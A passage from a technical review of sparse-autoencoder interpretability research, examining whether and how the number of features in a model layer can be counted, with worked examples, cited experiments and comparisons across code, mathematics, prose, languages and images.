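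Real SAEs therefore seem to use more latents per manifold than the economical solution requires. However, Bhalla and colleagues tested only two dictionary sizes, 8 and 16 times the width of the layer, so their results don't show whether the number of latents per manifold would keep growing in much larger dictionaries, which is what β describes. They also suggest that manifolds explain much of the disagreement between training runs, because the same curve can be divided up in many equally good ways.

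### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed list of features could exist even though SAEs differ so much. They start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a list of M. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, this list is essentially the only economical one. Any dictionary that reproduces every activation needs at least K active features on some inputs, and at least 2K if it has fewer than M features. They call the features on this list atomic.

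A practical SAE is smaller than the full list and reconstructs activations only approximately. For this case they prove what they call the recovery principle. It says that a good dictionary of m latents contains every atomic feature whose frequency is large enough compared with the combined frequency of all the features beyond the m most common. If the features are numbered from the most common to the rarest, the condition for feature i is

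$$p_i \ge C\,T(m), \qquad T(m) = \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and more features meet the condition.

The proof first shows that if a dictionary accurately reconstructs inputs made from a particular set of K features, some K of its latents must span nearly the same space. Comparing overlapping sets then isolates single features. For example, if one set contains "cat" and "tennis" and another contains "cat" and "chess", the only direction the two spaces share is the one for "cat". The proof requires that no two features always occur together, though Peng and colleagues prove a similar result for hierarchies. It also requires an SAE with the right number of active latents and a loss close to the best possible.

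The theorem guarantees very few features at practical dictionary sizes. If the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to i^(−s), with s above 1, the guarantee covers on the order of m^(1−1/s) features. With s = 1.5, and ignoring the unknown constant, that is about 16 features for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 51 for one of 131,072. If s is below 1, as the firing frequencies in Gemma Scope suggest, many rare features keep T(m) high, and the guarantee may cover no features.

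Peng and colleagues found far more agreement than this. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions for one model and 69.4% for the other matched a direction in every larger SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Matching latents by when they fired, instead of by direction, gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

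They also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of their directions matched across pairs of collections. For principal components, which depend heavily on the data, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero. The agreement between SAEs is therefore unlikely to come only from similarities between the collections.

Their account of splitting compares latents to molecules made of atoms. Suppose a model has atomic features for "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the dictionary has only one latent for them, that latent combines all three and fires for any pet. With two latents, the best choice is one for "pet and dog" and one for "pet and cat", so no latent fires for all pets. With three, the dictionary can represent each feature separately, so one latent again fires for all pets.

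Peng and colleagues found this pattern in latents for words beginning with certain letters. The table shows how often the latent for words beginning with "a" fired on words with four more specific beginnings.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those words instead of the general latent. At 131,072, the general latent fired on nearly all of them again, alongside a latent for each specific beginning. The specific latents also became more distinct, with the typical cosine similarity between latents for different two-letter beginnings falling from 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.01 in the largest.

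The larger SAEs also had more active latents, up to 128 compared with 32 in the smaller ones. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the general latent no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. The splitting therefore seems to come mainly from allowing too few active latents, so its reversal in the larger SAEs is weak evidence that a larger dictionary alone can bring general features back.

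### How far the two sides disagree

According to the recovery principle, small dictionaries miss the rarer features, so larger ones should contain novel latents, as Leask and colleagues found. Compound latents such as the one for Einstein would be molecules, which should separate in a dictionary with enough latents and enough activity.

In GPT-2, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 lowered the number of stable latents from 10,100 to 8,200, and Paulo and Belrose found the same trend in Pythia. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that too few active latents are the main cause of instability, since allowing more should then make training runs agree better. These experiments held the dictionary size fixed, so the extra activity may have gone into dividing up features the dictionary was too small to separate.

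Persistence across sizes is also weak evidence about rare features. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, or 2% of the latents in the largest dictionary. These are mostly common features, which both sides would expect to persist. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) studied models trained on chemical structures and found that larger dictionaries strictly recovered only 55% to 65% of a smaller dictionary's latents in the deeper layers. Recovery was better near the input.

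A match at a cosine similarity of 0.7 can't rule out manifolds either. Suppose one SAE divides a circle between four latents 90° apart, and another does the same from a different starting angle. Each latent is at most 45° from one in the other SAE, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.707 and all four count as matches, although neither SAE's choice of directions is more correct. An SAE with 24 evenly spaced latents on the same circle would also match them.

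Peng and colleagues reply that correlations between atomic features could produce what looks like a manifold, and they show that small sets of latents can reproduce the manifolds for dates and colours. On this view, the latents for years are real features that happen to occur in a regular pattern. Bhalla and colleagues regard the curve as the real object and the latents as pieces of it. The two interpretations give different counts from the same dictionary, and we can't use the matching results to choose between them. The evidence for atomic features comes only from embedding models. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the residual streams of language models, where most of the evidence of instability comes from.

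### What a count would have to report

These experiments rule out using a dictionary's size, or its number of live latents, as the number of features, but they don't rule out counting features altogether. A defensible count would include only latents that recur between training runs. *Position* (2025) argues that interpretability research should prioritize this kind of consistency. The theory it reviews gives conditions under which a dictionary is unique apart from order and scale, but nobody knows whether real activations meet them, so researchers have to measure the agreement between runs.

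A report of the figure would also need to give the model, layer, type of SAE, dictionary size, number of active latents, amount of training data and rule for matching latents. For the layer of GPT-2 in the earlier table, it would be accurate to report "between 8,200 and 13,300 stable latents in dictionaries of 16,384, depending on the type of SAE", but not "GPT-2 has 8,600 features at this layer". Applying the same procedure to an untrained copy of the model would show how many matches occur without any learned features.

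A claim about the total number of features would need evidence that the number of matching latents levels off as the dictionary grows. A falling percentage of matches isn't enough, because the number can still be rising. If 60% of latents match in a dictionary of 10,000 and 30% in one of 100,000, the number of matches has risen from 6,000 to 30,000. Even if the number did level off, the estimate would cover only features common enough to appear in the training data.

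Researchers would also have to report how many latents belong to the same manifold or combine the same simpler features. Bhalla and colleagues group latents by whether they tend to fire together or exclude one another. This separated known manifolds better than comparing the latents' directions did. Grouping matters most when researchers compare domains. If code combines a few properties in many ways, as in the example of colours and shapes, an SAE could use more latents for code than for prose even if code has fewer features.

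## Weighted counts, and tests where the true number is known

A plain count gives the same weight to a latent that fires on every line of code and to one that fires once in a million tokens. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) weights each latent by how active it is and calls the result the number of effective features. The measure was tested on small networks with known features. Other researchers have since built much larger artificial datasets with known features, and current SAEs recover only some of those features.

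### Counting by share of activation

The calculation starts by adding up each latent's activation over a sample of inputs and dividing by the total for all latents. This gives the latent's share, pᵢ. The effective feature count is

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where H is the Shannon entropy of the shares. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F is 2.6. In general, F is the number of equally active latents that would have the same entropy.

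Ecologists use the same formula to measure the diversity of species. It belongs to a family called Hill numbers:

$$^{q}D = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

A higher q gives rare items less weight. With q = 0, every latent that ever fires counts as one. As q approaches 1, the formula approaches F. With q = 2, it gives the inverse Simpson count, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. The table shows all three counts for lists in which the i-th feature's share is proportional to 1/i.

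| Features in the list | Plain count (q = 0) | Entropy count (q = 1) | Inverse Simpson count (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 180 | 34 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 10,900 | 126 |

Making the list a thousand times as long multiplies the entropy count by 60 and the inverse Simpson count by less than four. Weighted counts therefore depend less than a plain count on whether a sample contains the rarest features, but they also provide little information about how many rare features there are.

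Weighting doesn't remove the effect of feature splitting. If every latent splits into two equally active halves that never fire together, all three counts double. If only one latent splits, the effect on F depends on its share of the total activation. For example, splitting a latent with a 10% share into ten equal parts raises F by 26%.

It is safer to treat F as a measure of how evenly the activation is spread over the latents. Bereska and colleagues interpret it as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so that F divided by the actual number of neurons measures superposition. This is too strong, because a thousand features need a thousand perpendicular directions however unequal their shares are, so 180 neurons could not carry the features in the first row without interference. F also doesn't account for how many features are active at once.

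A few very active latents can distort the shares. Some models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values on a few tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that these can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along one direction, which each SAE training run rebuilds from a different set of latents. They did not study entropy counts, but the effect on F could be large. If ten latents shared 90% of the activation equally and a thousand others shared the rest equally, F would be only 22. Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the SAE. In affected models, between 4% and 39.5% of the 50 most important latents recurred in another run without this step, and between 73% and 99.5% did with it.

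### Effective counts in small networks

Bereska and colleagues trained 100 small networks to compress 20 features into 5 neurons, varying how sparse the features were. They calculated a reference value for each network from its weights, then trained an SAE with 40 latents on the activations alone. The SAE-based estimates correlated with the reference values at 0.94. The measure therefore ranked the networks well, but doubling every estimate would not change the correlation.

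Bereska and colleagues also tested whether F levels off as the dictionary grows. The networks had 64 neurons and learned three tasks, each of which was to decide whether four binary digits contain an odd number of ones. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the number of neurons. F levelled off when the weight on the SAE's sparsity penalty was at least 0.1. At 0.01, it kept rising as latents split into finer pieces, and at 10 the penalty suppressed the features. A plateau therefore depends on a suitable penalty, and in a language model researchers have no known answer to help them choose one. Bereska and colleagues advise using F to compare networks measured in the same way, not as an absolute count.

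The most convincing absolute counts come from algorithmic tasks. Bereska and colleagues used Tracr, which converts short programs into transformer weights, to build networks that reverse or sort sequences of up to five symbols. They found about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting, both in these networks and in transformers trained from scratch. The converted reversal network had 45 dimensions, far more than it needed. When the researchers compressed the networks, F stayed below or about equal to the number of dimensions, and further compression lowered F and eventually destroyed performance. The networks therefore showed no sign of superposition, probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input. F agrees with the width at which performance suffers, which is good evidence for these counts, but the tasks are far simpler than real programming.

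Another experiment tracked F while a small network learned to add numbers modulo 53, where the result wraps around to zero at 53. Such networks often memorise their training examples long before they can solve new ones. F fell sharply when the network began to generalise. This fits the idea that a rule needs fewer features than a list of memorised answers, although the evidence comes from one small network.

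F also depends on how a network is trained, even when the task stays the same. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced F by up to half. Training on images altered to fool the network raised F to as much as twice its starting value with two image classes, but cut it by up to 60% with ten. F therefore describes a particular trained network and doesn't directly give the number of features a task requires.

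For a language model, Bereska and colleagues used existing SAEs with 32,768 latents for each part of Pythia-70M. The count was highest in an early layer, but the paper gives two values for this peak. The text gives 5,600 effective features from 21,000 active latents, while a figure caption gives 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons. The layer has 512 neurons, so 10,000 is about 20 times as many and 5,600 is about 11 times. Bereska and colleagues do not explain the difference. Across the layers, the count rose, fell, rose again and finally fell. They compare this pattern to the early peak in intrinsic-dimension curves.

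### Choosing a dictionary by description length

F depends on which dictionary the researcher uses. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that describes the activations in the fewest bits at a given level of accuracy. For a dictionary of D latents with L0 active on each input, the length is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

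where B is the number of bits needed for each latent's strength, and log₂ D is the number needed to identify the latent. The dictionary itself also takes bits, but its cost per input becomes negligible in a large sample. A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active latents, but each one takes more bits to identify. The best size balances these two costs.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active on each token. At 7 bits per strength, each token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 numbers directly would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary could also have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, with one active at a time. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but it multiplies the two terms in brackets. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006 bits. The SAE still has the shortest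 description, but by a much smaller margin. It is also the only one of the three that loses information.

The criterion also determines when splitting is worthwhile. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. An SAE could use two latents, one for each feature, or three, for "A only", "B only" and "both". A penalty on activity favours the three, as in the earlier example of coloured shapes. Description length favours them only when A and B occur together often enough. If A and B are independent, two latents take 0.94 bits per input and three take 0.95. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, two latents still take 0.94 bits but three take only 0.69.

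Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The dictionary that gave the shortest description had latents resembling pen strokes. Narrower dictionaries had latents for small fragments, while wider ones had latents for nearly whole digits. Strokes are a sensible result, but nobody knows the true number of features in handwritten digits. Earlier experiments by Bricken and colleagues on artificial data provide stronger evidence, because the entropy curve had a "bounce" where the dictionary size matched the correct number of features.

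The chosen size still depends on how much error the researcher will accept, as it does with an error curve. A stricter tolerance may require more latents. The criterion can only select from the dictionaries the researcher has trained, and the one that gives the shortest description may still mix features.

### How many known features SAEs recover

Artificial data can reveal how many features an SAE misses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to be more realistic than earlier tests. It generates activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Of these, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees, where each feature has up to four more specific features directly below it. Only one of those four can be active at a time, and only when the feature above it is active. The other 5,504 features are not in trees. Some features are active much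 more often than others, and activity is partly correlated across features.

The benchmark's estimate that its features overlap about as much as a billion would in Gemma-2-2B is not evidence that Gemma has a billion features. The estimate uses the average overlap between each direction and its closest neighbour, which is about 0.15 in the benchmark. For random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, this average would be about 0.13 with a billion features and 0.15 with a trillion. Because overlap depends so weakly on the number of features, a small measurement error would greatly change the implied number.

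Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents, because they expect SAEs for real models to have fewer latents than there are features. An SAE this size can have separate latents for at most a quarter of the features. They measured how well each latent detects its closest feature with the F1 score, which is 1 for a detector with no false alarms or misses. The best type of SAE scored about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers scored 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so most of the error comes from the SAEs rather than from information missing in the activations.

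*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) trained 35 SAEs on the same data and matched their latents to the true directions. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. These averages don't give the share of features recovered, because an average of 0.79 could come from latents that are all moderately accurate or from a mix of perfect and useless ones.

Standard quality tests did not reliably identify the better SAEs. When Chanin used 16 latents to detect a single feature, accuracy was above 99% for almost every SAE, even though the SAEs varied widely in how well their directions matched the true features. On another common test, which removes unwanted associations from a classifier, a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

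Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report actual recovery rates in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Every feature was equally common in the experiment described earlier, in which TopK recovered nearly all of 3,200 features. They also ran a version in which the frequencies ranged from about one input in 300,000 to one in 16. Each SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct average number active, and all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features (about 1,380), while the other three types recovered 7% to 9% (about 220 to 290). Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

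In that experiment, the effective feature count F would be lower than the true number even with perfect recovery, because some features are more common than others. The activation shares of the 3,200 true features give an F of about 880, but F would be 3,200 if all the features were equally common. An estimate of 880 could therefore come from 880 equally common features or from several thousand with unequal frequencies.

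Rare features are hard to recover partly because the average correction to an SAE latent's direction during training is proportional to how often its feature occurs. With the same initial error, a feature present on one input in 10,000 gets a hundredth of the correction of a feature present on one in 100. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues designed BeFOND, a method that compensates for this (*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, 2026). It also estimates the latent activations for each input over several steps, so that overlapping features compete to explain the same activity. In a version of SynthSAEBench with a latent available for every feature, BeFOND recovered directions and detected rare features better than the other methods they tested.

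A measure can level off as the dictionary grows because the training method makes poor use of additional latents, even if the model has more features to find. When Vafaii and colleagues increased the dictionary size on Gemma-2-2B from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, the accuracy of single-latent classifiers rose by 1.8 percentage points with BeFOND, but by only about 0.6 points with each of two standard types of SAE.

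Counting only the latents that people can understand does not solve the problem either. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on Gemma-2-2B while keeping each latent's direction close to its random starting direction. Written descriptions of these latents predicted when they would fire, with an average accuracy of 88%, compared with 90% for a normal SAE. Counting understandable latents could therefore give nearly the same number for both.

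### Why the wrong L0 mixes features

The SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment had the correct L0, which researchers don't know for a real model. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that when L0 is set too low, training pushes the SAE toward the wrong directions.

Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions, both have strength 1 when present, and A is present on half of the inputs that contain B. The SAE has one latent for each feature but can use only one per input. With the correct directions, it reconstructs B perfectly when B is alone but misses one feature when both are present, so its average squared error on inputs with B is 0.5. Tilting B's latent about 32° towards A reduces the error to 0.19, because the latent then reconstructs part of A when both are present. Minimising the error therefore produces a latent that matches neither feature.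 If A and B rarely occurred together, B's latent would instead include a negative component of A.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with 50 correlated features, 11 of which were active on average. An SAE with L0 set to 11 learned all the features correctly. With L0 set to 5, every latent mixed features, yet the mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true directions and the same L0, so selecting for lower error would reject the correct dictionary. With L0 set to 18, the SAE mixed some features, but many of its latents were still correct. Lowering L0 to 11 during training repaired an SAE that had started with L0 too high, but raising it did not fully repair one that had started too low.

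Mixed latents share components, so their directions overlap more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measured the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latents, which was lowest at the correct L0 in their artificial data. On layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity rose steeply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 were also best at detecting concepts using only a few latents. In one of the Gemma layers, the similarity stayed near its minimum over a wide range of L0, so the method is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding an exact one.

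An L0 of about 200 is also a rough estimate of K, the number of features active at once. It is well above the 32 active latents in many of the reconstruction experiments described earlier. Those experiments mostly used other models, so 200 may not be right for them, but many of their latents could be mixtures of features. A single L0 may also not be correct for a whole dictionary. At an L0 of 750 in Gemma, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

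Description length doesn't help much in choosing L0 for a dictionary of fixed size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the criterion requires SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, and changing L0 at a fixed size changes that error.

An SAE may miss features even with a suitable L0. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that SAEs underestimate the strength of features that overlap with many others, and that some of these features disappear from the SAE's code. This would lower a plain count and distort the shares used to calculate F.

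### Correcting an estimate when the answer is unknown

A researcher could estimate the total number of features in a real model by dividing the number an SAE finds by its recovery rate on artificial data, but that rate depends on how unequal the feature frequencies are. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% or 43% of the known features when only this inequality changed. If it found 1,380 features in a real layer, the corrected total could be about 1,380 or 3,200. To choose between them, the researcher would need to know the frequencies of the features that the SAE missed.

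Artificial data is therefore better for rejecting a method than for calibrating it. A method that fails when every feature is a fixed direction is unlikely to succeed on a language model, where some features may be curves or surfaces. Success on artificial data is weaker evidence, because the researcher chose the number of features, their frequencies and how they combine.

For an unknown layer, description length is a reasonable way to choose between dictionaries with similar error, but the size of the chosen dictionary is not an estimate of the number of features. F is more useful for comparing how widely two kinds of input spread their activation over a dictionary. The comparison requires the same model, layer and SAE, and enough samples of each kind of input that F stops changing. Even then, the SAE may represent one kind of input better than the other. If code and prose each used 10,000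 equally common features, and the SAE found 40% of those for code but only 20% for prose, F would be 4,000 for code and 2,000 for prose.

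## Code, mathematics, prose and images compared

Koriagin and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison of domains. They trained separate SAEs on general web text, mathematical web pages and Python code, and kept the other conditions the same: layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, 32,000 latents, an average of 32 active per token, and 640 million training activations in total. They tested each SAE on new activations from its own domain and recorded how many unique activations it needed to come within a given distance of its best explained variance.

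| Training data | Best explained variance | Unique activations to come within 0.010 | Within 0.005 | Within 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical pages | 0.667 | 40 million | 80 million | 80 million |
| Web text | 0.680 | 20 million | 40 million | 80 million |
| Python | 0.716 | 20 million | 40 million | 80 million |

The difference in data requirements is weak evidence that mathematics has the most features and Python the fewest, because it depends on the tolerance and disappears at 0.0025. With 40 million unique activations, the SAE for mathematics was 0.0065 below its best result and the one for Python was 0.0036 below, so a tolerance of 0.007 would put both at 40 million. Each figure also comes from a single training run, so such small differences could be chance.

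Explained variance doesn't rank the domains either, because it measures the SAE's error against each domain's own variance. Suppose the web-text activations have a total variance of 100 and the SAE misses 32, so it explains 68%. If one more direction added 12.7 to the variance and the SAE reconstructed it perfectly, the error would still be 32, but the SAE would explain 80.7 out of 112.7, or 71.6%. A single feature could therefore account for the whole gap in explained variance between web text and Python.

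Because only 32 latents can be active at a time, a higher error could also mean that a domain has more features per token rather than more features in total, as with the larger models in the GPT-4 family. Results from a single dictionary size can't show which domain would keep improving as the dictionary grows. If one domain scores 0.70 and gains 0.005 with each doubling of the dictionary, and another scores 0.67 and gains 0.02, the second catches up after two doublings.

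The model may also have learned one domain better than another. A model trained on little code in a programming language may represent only that language's brackets, keywords and most common names. An SAE could reconstruct those activations easily, and the language would look simple because the model had learned little of it.

### A dictionary that stops growing by itself

The researchers chose the dictionary size in these experiments. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a clustering method in which the data determines the size. The method subtracts a typical activation from each new one and scales the result to length 1. If the result is close enough to a stored example, it joins that example's region. Otherwise it becomes a new example with its own region. The process stops when a whole batch of activations produces no new region.

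Rumbelow applied this to three kinds of text in Gemma-2-2B: conversations with an AI assistant, grade-school math problems from GSM8K, and short Python exercises. The distance threshold at each layer came from general text and was the same for all three.

| Layer | Conversations | School mathematics | Python exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58 regions | 50 | 44 |
| 12 | 73 | 62 | 42 |
| 20 | 89 | 54 | 42 |

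Code has the fewest regions at every layer, which fits its high explained variance in Llama. The two studies disagree about mathematics, which was harder to reconstruct than web text in one but has fewer regions than conversation in the other. The difference may come from the data, since school word problems cover a much narrower range of mathematics than pages from across the web. Python exercises are also a narrow sample of programming.

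The numbers are small because the threshold was coarse. On general text at layer 12, the method produces 325 regions at this threshold and 20,295 at a much finer one. Each activation belongs to exactly one region but can have many active features, so the number of regions is not the number of features. Rumbelow cautions that the count may measure how many distinct regions a model uses for a domain rather than the domain's complexity.

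The stopping rule may also favour code. The build for code at layer 4 ended after 13,755 activations, so its batches must have been small. If a batch of 5,000 independent activations contains no new region, new regions could still appear as often as once in about 1,700 activations, at the upper limit with 95% confidence. A larger batch with no new region would lower that limit. Rumbelow did not measure how the counts change when the rule requires a longer stretch without new regions.

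### Counting latents by language

Published counts of latents by domain mostly compare natural languages. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) examined about two million latents across the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, using texts in 15 languages. They considered only latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in some language. They called a latent specific to a language if it fired less than half as often in every other language. They found 540 specific latents, an average of 36 per language, and 503 shared by two or more languages.

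These thresholds limit the count whatever the language contains. The SAEs had 32 latents active per token, so fewer than 320 latents in a layer can each fire on more than 10% of tokens, which keeps the count for one language below 5,120 over 16 layers. A latent for the Thai word for "river" would fire far too rarely to qualify. The 540 latents are therefore common markers of a language, and the count leaves out most of what a model knows in that language.

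Another criterion gives a much lower figure, one or two latents per language in a layer. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) ranked latents by their average activation in one language minus their average in nine others. In most languages, one latent scored far higher than the rest. Removing the directions of the top two from the model's activations harmed its predictions in that language much more than in others. Even these top latents can overlap between languages. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked latent for French was also among the top two for Spanish.

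A count for code would depend on the threshold in the same way. A strict threshold would include latents for indentation and brackets, while a loose one would also include every general latent that ever fires on a program.

The count would also depend on the dictionary's training data and size. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five public collections of SAEs. Llama Scope was trained on the text collection SlimPajama, the paper's own SAEs on educational web pages, and the other three on proprietary data. A dictionary trained on little code will have few latents for rare features of code, even if the model represents many. For one of its models, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides a dictionary of about 32,000 latents with 50 active and another of about 128,000 latents with 100 active. A count from the larger dictionary could be several times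 as high for the same model and code.

### Why the counts do not add up

Domains share latents, so adding their counts includes some latents more than once. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) gives definitions for languages that also work for other domains. A latent is frequent in a domain if it fires on at least a share τ of the domain's texts, and unique to that domain if it reaches τ in no other. Let C, M and P be the sets of latents that are frequent in code, mathematics and prose. The number of different latents is

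$$|C\cup M\cup P| = |C|+|M|+|P|-|C\cap M|-|C\cap P|-|M\cap P|+|C\cap M\cap P|$$

Suppose a dictionary has 6,000 latents that are frequent in code, 5,000 in mathematics and 9,000 in prose. Code and mathematics share 3,000 of them, code and prose 3,500, and mathematics and prose 4,000. All three share 2,500. The number of latents frequent in at least one of the three is 20,000 − 10,500 + 2,500, or 12,000, so adding the three counts would overstate it by two-thirds.

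In this example, code uses 6,000 latents, 2,000 of them unique to it. A dictionary for code alone would need all 6,000, while one that already covered mathematics and prose would need only 2,000 more. Either figure could appear in a paper as "the number of code features".

Which latents count as unique also depends on the threshold. With τ at 1%, a latent that fires on 1.1% of programs and 0.9% of prose texts counts as unique to code, although it fires almost equally often in both.

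The 15 languages have 1,043 distinct latents, of which 540 are specific to one language and 503 are shared. Adding up a separate count for each language would include every shared latent between 2 and 15 times, overstating the total as somewhere between 1,546 and 8,085.

The overlap between languages changes with depth. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained 12-layer models on five languages. They used cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that read the activations at one layer and predict the outputs of parts of that layer and later ones. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of its firing across languages, scaled so that 1 means it fires equally in all five. A latent that fires equally in only two languages, and never in the others, scores 0.43. The average score was highest in the middle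 layers, so adding together the feature counts for each language would probably cause the most double counting there. A model trained without English had the same pattern, but a smaller four-layer model did not.

Even two texts from one domain activate different latents. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) measured this in Gemma-3-27B with the Jaccard overlap, the number of latents active in both texts divided by the number active in either. The overlap averaged 0.73 when the same Serbian sentence appeared in Latin and Cyrillic script, and 0.63 for two paraphrases in one language. If both texts activate the same number of latents, an overlap of 0.63 means about 77% of the latents active in one are also active in the other. A comparison of code with prose therefore needs a baseline, because some of the difference would also appear between two prose paraphrases.

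These calculations assume a single dictionary for all domains. If each domain had its own dictionary, researchers would first have to decide which latents match. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same data may share only 30% of their latents, so little overlap between code and prose dictionaries would be weak evidence that the domains have different features.

### Images

Even the number of latents active at once is hard to compare between images and text, because the units of input differ. *Prisma* (2025), a toolkit for interpreting vision models, reports about 500 active latents per patch in CLIP-B/32, a model trained to match images with captions. SAEs for GPT-2 small have 12 to 74 active latents per token, with comparable explained variance. Images may contain more features at once, or training methods designed for text may work poorly on them. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels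 may also contain more than a fragment of a word. *Prisma*'s adjustment for this reduces 479 latents per patch to about 120.

The 500 latents are unlikely to be 500 separate features. The layer has 768 dimensions and, by the compressed-sensing formula with a factor of 2, could represent only about 57 active features at once out of 50,000. Many of the latents probably describe fine variations in a smaller number of features. Because 500 is close to the width of the layer, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the SAE has found the right directions.

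Some models represent images and text in the same space, so a photograph of a zebra and the words "a zebra in the savannah" could activate the same latent. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) studied four such models and found that standard SAEs tended to learn separate latents for images and text. SAEs that used matching pursuit, which picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next, had many latents that responded to both. If 1,000 concepts occurred in both forms, a standard SAE might have 2,000 latents for them and a matching-pursuit SAE 1,000, so the feature count would differ even though the model was the same.

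The choice of training tokens can also bias the comparison. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), SAEs trained on text tokens explained more variance than SAEs trained on image tokens or on both. But all of them started from dictionaries for a text-only language model, which gave text an advantage. *Line of Sight* (2025) emphasises that researchers have to balance the numbers of image and text tokens. If nine-tenths of the tokens came from images, training would favour latents for images regardless of how many features images have.

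Researchers can instead count latents that match known categories. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) did this for all 40 layers of the image model DINOv2 in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. For each latent, they recorded which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes activated it, then found the smallest category containing all those classes in WordNet, a hierarchy of English words. The latent's score is the share of the category's classes that activate it, so a latent that fires for three of four classes scores 0.75. Of 491,520 latents, 479 scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions. In one layer, the latents scoring above 0.99 included ones for whales, woodwind instruments and warships.

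These 479 latents are only 0.1% of the total, but they are good evidence that the SAEs found real categories, because random directions rarely did. They can't be used to estimate how many features images have, because the test can't identify latents for colours, textures or positions, and the SAEs received only one summary vector per image.

Vision researchers usually state dictionary size as an expansion factor, the number of latents divided by the width of the layer. Olson and colleagues tried factors of 8, 16 and 32. Splitting also happens in vision models. *Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026) used a factor of 16 for brain scans, where smaller dictionaries gave broader latents and larger ones encouraged splitting. An expansion factor has no fixed relation to the number of features, although it makes dictionaries for layers of different widths look comparable. A factor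 of 16 gives 12,288 latents in a layer of 768 dimensions and 65,536 in a layer of 4,096.

### Weather, proteins and dead latents

In scientific models, some latents reflect the model's design. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained SAEs on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather-forecasting model. One SAE, with 4,096 latents and 32 active at a time, had a latent that tracked tropical cyclones. Others tracked the extent of sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. But some latents fired at particular points of the model's internal grid, often regardless of the weather. A count of live latents would include these, even though they represent nothing about the atmosphere.

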